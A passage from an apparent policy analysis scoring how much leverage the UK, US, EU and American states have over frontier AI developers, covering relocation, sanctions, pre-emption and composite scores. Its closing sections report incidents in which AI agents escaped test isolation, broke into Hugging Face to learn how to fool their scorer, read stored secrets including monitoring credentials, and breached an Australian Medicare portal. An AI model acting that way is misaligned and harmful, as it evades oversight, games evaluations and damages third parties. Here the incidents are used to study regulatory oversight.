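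3. A company could not abandon its American assets and start again. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the computing power, have almost all their AI data centres in the US. Nearly every major international bank does business there too, so a company under American sanctions would struggle even to pay salaries.
4. Officials would want to stop it. The essay compares the departure of a frontier developer to Lockheed Martin, the defence contractor, announcing a move to Canada.

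If these premises hold, an American developer cannot bargain with Washington by threatening to relocate. It has to comply or try to change the government's mind.

The premise about chips has the best support, because the US has restricted chip exports for years and has clear legal power to do so. Data centres are also hard to hide. Even a company that built its own abroad would need new chips every few years, and the US could threaten to cut manufacturers off from American equipment and software if they supplied that company.

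The legal case for freezing money is good but not certain. Courts ruled against tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA, though the essay reasonably argues that blocking a transaction is a restriction, whereas a tariff is a tax. The TikTok case is a more awkward precedent, because in 2020 federal judges stopped Trump from banning the app under IEEPA, partly on the grounds that the Act doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials". A developer could argue that model weights are information, but it couldn't use that argument to unfreeze its bank accounts.

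It is less clear whether a company could lawfully take its weights abroad. The essay treats this as illegal, but one commenter objected that model weights are not under export controls. The Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule within months. The June 12 directive then restricted foreign access to two particular models. A developer planning to leave would therefore have to assume that officials could send it a similar directive as soon as they heard of the plan.

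Political will is the hardest premise to test, because no frontier developer has tried to leave. Another commenter asked why a government that lets Nvidia sell chips to China would stop an AI company from moving. The essay's answer is that Nvidia's profits, jobs and taxes stay in the US, while a departing developer would take some of its own away. It would also be easier for a government to stop chip sales later than to bring back a company.

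The events of June support the essay. The administration gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to cut off foreign users, so it would probably try to stop Anthropic from becoming a foreign company. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic doesn't show that officials would welcome its departure, since Hegseth had also threatened to force the company to keep supplying Claude.

### Leaving slowly

A company could relocate gradually by building its new data centres abroad. Over a few years, where it installs new chips matters more than where its current ones are. Suppose a developer starts with 100 units of computing power, all in the US, then doubles its total every year and puts half of the new capacity overseas. After three years, 350 of its 800 units would be overseas.

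| | Total | Abroad | Share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| After 1 year | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| After 2 years | 400 | 150 | 37.5% |
| After 3 years | 800 | 350 | 44% |

After three years, the developer has three and a half times its original computing power outside the US without having moved any chips. The share abroad stays below half, so the plan would even have satisfied a since-rescinded Biden administration rule requiring companies to keep at least half their computing power in the US.

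The developer would still be worse off if it left. Its 350 units would be less than half the computing power of a rival that had grown at the same rate and stayed. It would also need American cooperation to replace its foreign chips as they aged. Slow offshoring therefore makes leaving less ruinous but still unattractive, and it would give officials three years to notice the move.

American voters may speed up the move abroad. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reported that more than 30 local measures restricting data centres passed in November. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If developers can't build at home, the federal government will find it harder to object when they build abroad. Each foreign site would also give its host country some leverage over the developer.

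Staff are much easier to move than chips. Former Meta and Google DeepMind employees founded the French developer Mistral, and the US did not try to stop them. Up to 70% of technical staff at leading American labs are foreign-born, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Many of them could presumably work in another country, and a directive that denies them access to their employer's models gives them a reason to consider it.

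Departing researchers can't take the weights, the chips or the company's money, though, and would have trouble raising enough to replace them. A commenter on the Redwood essay cited 2025 venture investment of $340 billion in the US and $58 billion in Europe. Even if the researchers succeeded, their old employer would still be in San Francisco and subject to the same laws. The US would lose talent and perhaps gain a foreign competitor, but it would keep its leverage over the existing developer.

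### Offers from other countries

Anthropic's disputes with Washington have brought it several invitations. In spring 2026, after the company's clash with the Pentagon, British officials drew up proposals for a larger London office and a second stock market listing, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Neither would have moved the company's headquarters. The officials, backed by the prime minister's office, planned to present the proposals to Amodei during a visit in late May.

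After the June 12 directive, Alexander Proell, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Virkkunen suggesting that the EU explore the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic inside the bloc. According to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026), he offered legal certainty, market access and capital. He did not explain how the move would work, and admitted that people would doubt it was possible. The Austrian government published the letter at the end of June, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls within days, which removed the immediate reason for the offer.

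Anthropic has expanded abroad in a more ordinary way. In *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that the company had opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum with Singapore's government on AI safety and model evaluation, but did not say how many people would work in the office. Singapore may gain some access to Anthropic's models, but the US loses no leverage over the company.

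None of these governments can offer a replacement for American chips and data centres. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no country, including China, was close enough to the US in either to make the Trump administration reconsider (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). A commenter on the Redwood essay suggested that a small host country might grow more independent once a company there had built very powerful AI. But the company would have to get its chips out of the US before it could build that AI, so this possibility is little help to a developer deciding whether to leave.

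### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have often kept AI products out of Europe, though usually for months, not for good.

| Product | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | The data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | OpenAI blocked Italian users, then returned after about four weeks with new privacy measures |
| Google's Bard chatbot, May 2023 | Ireland's data protection regulator had unanswered questions | Google launched it in the EU in July, two months after most of the world |
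| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, June 2024 | Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law | Apple released it in the EU in spring 2025 |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text), July 2024 | Meta cited the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment | Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 still excluded companies based in the EU |

A company may have reasons for withholding a product beyond the one it states. Apple was opposing the Digital Markets Act in several ways, so delaying a feature also helped it argue that the law hurt European consumers. None of these companies withheld a product to avoid a safety test under the AI Act, because the Commission could not yet demand one.

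Three of the four products did reach Europe, in most cases after the company changed something to satisfy a regulator. That suggests the European market is valuable enough to bring companies back. Meta's decision is different because Llama was free to download, so excluding European companies from its licence lost Meta some influence among software developers but little direct revenue. A regulator has the least leverage over a developer that makes no money from the model.

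Threats to leave altogether have been less serious. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. The EU later adopted specific duties for general-purpose models, but OpenAI stayed and signed the Code of Practice in 2025. OpenAI had more success with lobbying. The company had argued that general-purpose systems should not face the heavier duties of the high-risk category, and the final law did not automatically place them in it.

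### When is it worth leaving the EU?

If the developer in the earlier example, with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, makes a fifth of its sales in the EU at a profit margin of 40%, it earns a profit of $4 billion a year there on sales of $10 billion. The largest single fine for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models would be $1.5 billion. If the developer left the EU to avoid that fine, it would give up more than twice that amount in profit in the first year alone, and the Commission could still fine it for breaches it committed before leaving.

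The result does not depend on the company's size. If s is the EU's share of turnover, m the profit margin there and n the number of maximum fines the developer expects each year, leaving pays only if

m × s < 0.03 × n

because both sides are shares of the same turnover. Here m × s is 0.08, so the developer would need to expect at least three maximum fines a year before leaving made sense. With one fine a year, it would leave only if its European margin fell below 15%.

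The margin m should count only the costs that leaving would save, such as running the servers for European customers. It should exclude the cost of training models, because the developer would spend the same amount on training whether or not it sold them in Europe. Many AI companies lose money overall, but they can still have a high m and therefore a strong reason to stay.

Withholding a single model costs far less than leaving Europe. Suppose the new model would raise European profits by a tenth, or $400 million a year. Withholding it for six months would cost $200 million. If European customers switching to a competitor also reduced the developer's existing European profit by 5% for a year, that would cost another $200 million. The total is a tenth of the cost of leaving for a year, and the developer would avoid a European test of the model before launching it elsewhere.

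This limits how much the Commission can demand for any one model. If officials wanted a change that would cost $1 billion, our developer would keep the model out of Europe for six months and hope for better terms. It would be more likely to accept a demand that applied to models it already sold in Europe, because it could avoid that demand only by withdrawing a product customers were using.

### Why moving to Texas doesn't escape Californian law

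In 2024, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that this made no sense, because the bill covered any company that did business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main stated objection was that the bill regulated models by size instead of by how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, so the warning at most delayed and weakened regulation.

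Wiener was right about the law. American states can regulate what companies sell to their residents and sue out-of-state sellers over those sales. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. In a case closer to AI, the social network X moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas in 2024 but still went to court that November to challenge a Californian law on election deepfakes.

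To escape California's rules, a developer would have to stop selling in the state, which produces about 14% of American economic output. If our developer made half its sales in the US and California's share matched its economy, it would sell $3.5 billion a year there and, at the same 40% margin, earn $1.4 billion in profit. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Blocking Californians would also be awkward, since many corporate customers elsewhere have offices or staff in the state.

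A move might still weaken California's control over models that a developer uses only internally. The pork case concerned goods sold in the state, so a company that trained a model in Texas and let only its Texan staff use it would have a better argument that California was regulating conduct in another state. Relocation is therefore more likely to weaken SB 53's duty to report on internal use than its duties for products.

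In 2025, OpenAI's leaders again discussed leaving California, this time in case the state obstructed the company's conversion into a more conventional for-profit. Funding of $19 billion depended on the conversion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move.

The state prevailed in that exchange. On 27 October, Bonta and OpenAI signed a memorandum setting out the conditions under which he would not oppose the restructuring (California Attorney General, 2025). MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to prioritise safety, use its charitable assets for their intended purpose and remain in California. Bonta had this power because OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general oversee charities' assets.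 He would have no comparable way to make Anthropic or Meta promise to stay.

### Federal pre-emption

A developer that wants to escape state law would do better to persuade Congress to override it than to move. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are forms of pre-emption. One federal law could remove the duties imposed by every state at once, without the developer losing customers or employees. Albert Hirschman would have called this voice, meaning an attempt to change the rules from within, but for a state like California the effect would be much like that of exit.

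Congress has tried several times to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 a proposed moratorium on these laws collapsed after Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz within a day, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

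President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws.

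None of this cancels a state law, and a president can't repeal one by order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that the Federal Trade Commission can't override state law either. But pressure can work without a legal victory. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. California, which has more money and lawyers than Colorado, has kept SB 53.

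Congress is now mostly debating how much state law to override. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed their original bill but thought a version with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 covers risk transparency and incident reporting but does not require outside audits.

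The bill would not affect generally applicable laws, so California could probably still bring a case like its lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on such laws. But the state could no longer use AI-specific reports to learn what had gone wrong.

On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and another state gave them 24. The 24-hour deadline would survive under a floor but might not under the July bill. California's 15-day deadline would give way to the federal one under either approach, so developers there would have to report faster. A floor would therefore prevent developers from using federal law to escape stricter state rules, which broad pre-emption would allow. Courts would still have to decide which rule was "more protective", which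 is harder when a state requires faster reports and Congress requires fuller ones.

There is a reasonable argument for overriding state laws if the federal replacement is strong. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That draft would restrict developers much more than SB 53 does. Developers escape regulation only if Congress removes state duties and puts little in their place.

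By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a pre-emption law, and neither the task force nor the Federal Trade Commission's theory had produced a court ruling. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported in October that some Democrats feared Republicans would rush a bill through after the midterm elections. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Hashim expects a tougher federal law with narrower pre-emption in the first few months of 2027. It would still need Trump's signature. These developments make a complete exemption from state law less likely than it seemed a year ago.

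### Customers can leave too

Even if a government can stop a developer from leaving, the developer's customers may still go elsewhere. If officials delay or withdraw an American model, customers can switch to a Chinese open-weight model and run it on their own computers, beyond the officials' control.

The day after the June 12 directive, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could use it, regardless of borders. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the loss of Mythos and Fable as a warning against relying on a single option. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of traffic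 among the top models in 2026.

These facts are weaker evidence about export controls than they first appear. Z.ai must have started training its model before the directive, so the directive changed the company's advertising more than its plans. Lower prices could explain nearly all of the growth on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily and are probably more sensitive to price than a bank with a long contract, so the 61% figure can't be taken as a share of the whole market. Leicht makes the more modest assessment that Chinese models are an attractive back-up for some uses.

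Still, AISI found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which limits how long a government can usefully delay a release. Suppose the gap is six months and officials hold back a dangerous American model for eight. In the last two months of the delay, anyone could download an equally capable model without the American developer's safeguards, so the delay would mostly reduce the developer's sales.

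A government can press hard for access and information without driving many customers away. Customers rarely choose a model according to whether its developer answered a regulator's questions, and a test that fits into the normal period before launch does not affect them. The government has to be more careful about forcing the sudden withdrawal of a model, because a customer who has lost a model once may keep a Chinese one as a back-up long after officials restore the American one.

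### Hold scores

| Hold, on paper / in use | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| US federal government | 4 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 3 |
| EU | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| American states | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 |

A government that has made no binding demand on frontier developers scores 0 however large its market, because they have nothing to escape.

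That rule explains the dip in the US score. The federal government could have blocked a relocation at all three dates. But at the end of 2025 it imposed no reporting duty and had not yet used export controls against a model, so a developer could have ended its voluntary testing agreement and carried on. If the score measured only how hard it is to leave the country, the US would get a 4 on paper at all three dates. The in-use score for 2026 is 3 because a developer that left would lose its chips and finance, but the government has never had to stop one.

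The EU scores 2 on paper from 2025, when its duties for general-purpose models began, because a developer would have to give up a major market to escape them entirely. It scores 1 in use because companies have shown they can withhold a single model from the EU at a modest cost. Meta's licences might justify a 0, since Meta lost hardly any revenue.

The states' in-use score is higher than the EU's because SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses internally, so keeping one model off the Californian market would not free the developer from the law. No developer is known to have stopped selling in California because of SB 53. But the fines are so small that none has had much reason to, and a reader who wants to see the states' leverage tested first could prefer a score of 1. If Congress broadly pre-empted state law, both scores could fall to 0.

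Britain scores 0 because a developer can skip AISI's tests and keep its British customers, offices and contracts. A law that made testing a condition of sale would raise the score to 1 for most American companies, which would have to give up some sales to avoid a test. It would constrain Google DeepMind more, because much of its research staff is in London.

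## How do the US, UK, EU and American states compare overall?

In December 2026, the US federal government had the most practical leverage over frontier developers, and the EU had the most formal leverage. Britain had the least of both.

| December 2026, on paper / in use | Access | Compelled information | Sanctions | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| US federal government | 2 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 4 / 3 |
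| EU | 3 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| American states | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 |

The information column includes two revisions. The federal in-use score is 2 instead of 1 because Anthropic promised to report malicious activity when the Commerce Department lifted its controls. The states score 3 instead of 2, both on paper and in use, because California's attorney general used a subpoena to question OpenAI about safety.

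### The four profiles

Britain scores low throughout, and its scores on paper and in practice never differ by more than one level. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reaches a similar view. It lists ten gaps in British policy, including statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, controls on internal use and a power to stop. None concerns a developer's freedom to leave, although a testing law would be easier to enforce if leaving cost more.

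The widest gap of all is in US sanctions, which score 0 on paper and 4 in use. The newest US arrangements don't narrow it, because they are voluntary too. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), and in December they accepted deadlines. Besides hiring an auditor, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January. Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

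Leverage that depends on officials' discretion can also shift quickly when the officials or their priorities change. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISSI, apparently CAISI's new name, were answering informally to a White House office. That raised concerns about the independence of the people who test the models.

The EU's scores are nearly the reverse of the US's. For sanctions, the EU scores 4 on paper and 1 in use. For access, it scores 3 on paper and 1 in use. Officials are still working out how to use their right of access. The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations". Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies.

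Information is the only dimension on which the EU's practice matches its law, but even there the results are hard to judge. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The AI Act requires such reports "without undue delay", but according to Cornelißen, the Commission's spokesperson would not say when this one arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the duty. Martino Lena (2026) points to a deeper limit in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and no rule makes them disclose these as decisions, so a regulator can ask good questions and still get answers framed in the company's terms.

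The American states have the narrowest range of leverage, since they cannot test a model at all. Their powers in law and in practice are also the closest, differing only on sanctions, by one level.

### What changed after 2024

Each group of four numbers below gives access, compelled information, sanctions and hold, in that order.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
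| UK, on paper | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| UK, in use | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| US federal, on paper | 2, 3, 2, 4 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0, 4 |
| US federal, in use | 2, 2, 0, 3 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 4, 3 |
| EU, on paper | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 2 |
| EU, in use | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 3, 1, 1 |
| American states, on paper | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 2, 2 |
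| American states, in use | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 1, 2 |

Only the US lost formal leverage over the two years. Its score for compelled information fell from 3 to 1 and its score for sanctions fell from 2 to 0, both because Trump revoked Biden's order. Its score for hold fell to 0 in 2025, when developers had no binding federal demand to escape, and recovered in 2026.

The US went from weak to dominant within a year in the leverage it actually used. At the end of 2025, Britain was ahead of the US on sanctions, only because lawmakers had publicly criticised Google DeepMind, and level with it on the other three dimensions. By December 2026 the US was ahead on all four, and Britain's access had slipped back to its 2024 level.

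The EU rose from nothing to first place on paper, mostly on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. The EU's in-use scores therefore reflect only about four months of enforcement, and they could change a lot in 2027 without any new law. All of the American states' leverage also dates from 2026.

### Three ways to combine the scores

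Giving each government a single score requires deciding how far strength on one dimension should make up for weakness on another. The OECD and European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) sets out the main options for comparing countries.

Averaging the four scores lets strengths fully offset weaknesses. A geometric mean, the fourth root of the scores' product, lets them do so only in part. Taking the lowest score doesn't let them do so at all.

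| Invented profile | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 4, 4 | 3.25 | 2.83 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.75 | 2.71 | 2 |

The first government leads on both averages, and the second leads on the minimum. The first can test models, punish developers and keep them from leaving, but it otherwise learns only what they volunteer. The average is a fair summary if its tests reveal most of what it needs to know, but the minimum is fairer if it never hears about the incidents its other powers are meant to deal with.

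The method also affects which dimension a government has reason to improve. If the second government raises its 2 to a 3, its geometric mean becomes 3.00, but if it raises one of its 3s to a 4 instead, the result is only 2.91. The average is 3.00 either way, so a government that wanted a better average could ignore its weakest dimension.

The method used to combine scores can greatly change a country's rank. When the OECD applied several methods to a technology index of 23 countries, using the same data and equal weights, South Korea ranked fifth by the arithmetic mean and sixteenth by the geometric mean.

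### Combining the real scores

| December 2026, on paper / in use | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| US federal government | 1.75 / 3.00 | 0 / 2.91 | 0 / 2 |
| EU | 3.00 / 1.50 | 2.91 / 1.32 | 2 / 1 |
| American states | 1.75 / 1.50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The EU comes first on paper by all three methods, and the US comes first in use. These two profiles get identical results because each consists of a 2, two 3s and a 4.

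The geometric mean is a poor fit for these scales because a single 0 makes the whole result 0. California would score 0 overall, despite its subpoenas and fines, because the state can't test a model. The handbook recommends the geometric mean only for scores above zero.

The average treats the steps between levels as equal, which ordinal scales don't justify. The EU and the American states have the same average for use only because of this assumption. Both have a 3 and a 1, but the EU's other two scores are 1 and 1, while the states' are 0 and 2. Those pairs are equal only if going from 0 to 1 is worth as much as going from 1 to 2.

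The handbook also describes a method that needs only the order of the levels. It compares governments two at a time and counts the dimensions on which each is ahead, with half a point each for a tie. In use, the results are:

- The US beats the EU and the states by 3 to 1, and Britain by 4 to 0.
- The EU and the states draw, 2 to 2.
- The EU beats Britain by 3 to 1, and the states beat it by 2.5 to 1.5.

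Pairwise counting gives the same order as averaging, and the two methods also agree on paper. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption that the steps between levels are equal. But pairwise counting ignores the size of a lead, so the US's three-level lead over the EU on sanctions counts the same as the EU's one-level lead on information.

### How easily does the order change?

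Two of the most disputable scores are the EU's in-use scores for sanctions, which may be too low, and for hold, which may be too high. Moving each by one level gives these results:

| Change to the EU's in-use scores | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Place by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.32 | 1 | Tied second with the states |
| Sanctions from 1 to 2 | 1.75 | 1.57 | 1 | Second |
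| Hold from 1 to 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | Third |
| Both | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | Tied second with the states |

One disputed judgement can put the EU ahead of the states or behind them, but the US has the highest average and Britain the lowest either way. That also holds under other reasonable changes to the scores. If Meta's delay lowered federal access to 2 and federal information went back to 1, the US would still average 2.50, though its minimum would fall to 1, level with the EU's. If we treated the untested release of Mythos 5.1 as an isolated lapse, Britain's average would rise to 1.00, but it would still be last.

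The on-paper order depends more on whether unused or narrowly aimed powers count as law than on any one judgement. The federal on-paper scores leave out the Defense Production Act and Lutnick's threat of new controls on Anthropic. If both counted, the federal profile would be 2, 3, 4, 4, with an average of 3.25, ahead of the EU's 3.00. Counting both is generous, because it treats a letter to one company as a power over all of them.

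### Is a single total worth having?

According to the handbook, the public finds one total easier to interpret than many separate numbers, and a total can draw attention to a subject. The handbook also warns that a total can hide serious failings and make it harder to see what would fix them.

For state leverage, the risk that a single score will mislead outweighs its convenience, because governments with the same score can need different remedies. The EU and the American states both average 1.50 in use. The EU already has a right to test models and needs to exercise it, while California would have to pass a law to gain that right.

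The total also depends on the choice of weights, which its users may not notice. In an equally weighted average, a one-level gain in hold makes up for a one-level loss of access. Weights could instead reflect how much each dimension helps to prevent a catastrophe. The top and bottom of the ranking are robust enough to report in a sentence, but a government should use the full profile to decide on reforms.

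### Joint leverage

Two governments could have more leverage together than either has alone. If they shared everything and agreed on what they wanted, their joint score on each dimension would be at least the higher of their two scores. The EU and the US federal government would then score 3, 3, 4 and 3 in use. Their average of 3.25 would be only slightly higher than the US average alone, but the lowest score would rise from 2 to 3 because the EU would supply information the US lacks.

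Suppose the Commission learns by questioning a developer that its safeguards are much weaker than it has told the public. If the Commission acts alone, the developer can keep its next model out of Europe. The US government, with the same information, can restrict the model everywhere, and the developer cannot realistically leave US jurisdiction.

The American states and the federal government could also reach 3, 3, 4, 3 together without a treaty. But the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws instead of building on them.

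A partnership with Britain would not raise the EU's scores, because the EU already equals or exceeds Britain on every dimension. But the scores don't directly measure expertise, and AISI's experienced testers could help the AI Office design tests and train its staff without sharing confidential documents.

Countries that are only markets can also gain leverage by acting together. For the invented developer with a turnover of $50 billion, withholding a new model for six months from the EU, a fifth of its market, would cost $400 million. If countries with half of its sales made a joint demand, withholding the model from all of them would cost about $1 billion at the same rates, so they could insist on a change two and a half times as expensive as the EU could alone. A joint demand works only if the countries stick to it, and each would be tempted to accept the model early while the others waited.

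### What limits sharing?

The first obstacle is confidentiality. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, that they obtain while enforcing the Act. The Act also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only where necessary and under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A friendly relationship with the UK's AISI would therefore not be enough to let the AI Office send it OpenAI's answers.

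American secrecy is also a problem, because the unpublished testing framework may restrict what developers share with foreign governments. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that NIST publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on their function. If those criteria covered allied testing bodies, AISI could qualify for early access under a public rule and would depend less on White House favour.

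Trust may be harder to establish than confidentiality. A European regulator might hesitate to send a company's secrets to an American office whose staff report informally to the White House, because a court found that other officials had retaliated against Anthropic. Developers might also answer the Commission more cautiously if they expected US officials to read the replies. That could lower the quality of the information that makes joint leverage valuable.

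Governments may also want different things. The US has twice used its power as a home state in ways that threatened Britain's access to American models, and its leverage over a developer would not help the EU if the US government sided with that developer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the EU was nevertheless looking at a global AI deal after the American midterm elections.

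Prompt warnings about incidents would be an easier place to start. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. A warning can cover what happened and which systems are at risk without including source code or model weights. Governments could also share their questions instead of the answers. If the Commission told California which questions had exposed a weakness, the state's attorney general could ask the same company those questions in an investigation and lawfully use the answers.

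## Which dimension matters most for catastrophic-risk oversight?

The power to compel information from companies probably matters most for preventing a catastrophe, because the most alarming incidents of 2026 began inside companies, where officials couldn't see them. Testing a model before its release may matter more for preventing misuse by customers.

To prevent a catastrophe, officials have to learn that a danger may exist, judge how serious it is, act in time, and keep the developer subject to their authority throughout.

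| Step | Dimension that helps most | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that a danger may exist | Compelled information, then access | Nobody in government hears that a model has escaped from a test |
| Judge how serious it is | Access, then compelled information | Officials must choose between the company's account and its critics' |
| Act in time | Sanctions | Officials can only ask the developer to stop |
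| Keep the developer within reach | Hold | The developer pulls out of the arrangement |

The United States and Britain each show what happens when a step in oversight is missing. In June the Commerce Department acted against two of Anthropic's models on disputed facts, so outsiders still can't say whether it was right. In Britain, AISI can find and assess a danger, but ministers have no power to stop a release.

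### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI reduced the safeguards on its models for a large test of their maximum hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

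Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

A right to test models before release might not have covered one of the main attackers, which OpenAI (2026) described as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and AISI had found through testing that models like it could increasingly sustain complex hacking operations over long periods. But officials could not have learned from those tests that OpenAI would run thousands of agents in an environment the agents could break out of.

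Information about earlier incidents would have been more useful. Fortune (2026) reported that the prototype had escaped closed test environments on other occasions, without attacking another company, though OpenAI did not say when. If officials had known about one of these escapes before July, they could have asked what OpenAI had changed before it ran another test.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that California's reporting duty did not cover even the breach, because the attack hurt nobody and began during an evaluation.

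A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have come too late to stop the attack. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. A reporting duty therefore has to cover near misses, such as a model that escapes from a test but does no damage outside the company.

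Even if officials had been warned, they would have needed a way to make OpenAI pause. The company deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the breach, so it might have agreed to pause if asked beforehand, but it might also have decided that the test was too important to delay. Hold made no difference, because OpenAI was not trying to escape any government's demands.

### Incidents that companies miss

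An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A 72-hour reporting rule could have alerted officials in June if OpenAI knew about the breach then, but it would not have helped if the company found out only later. The case also shows that a report may not reach the country that suffers the harm, because a report to California's Office of Emergency Services would not automatically go to the Australian government.

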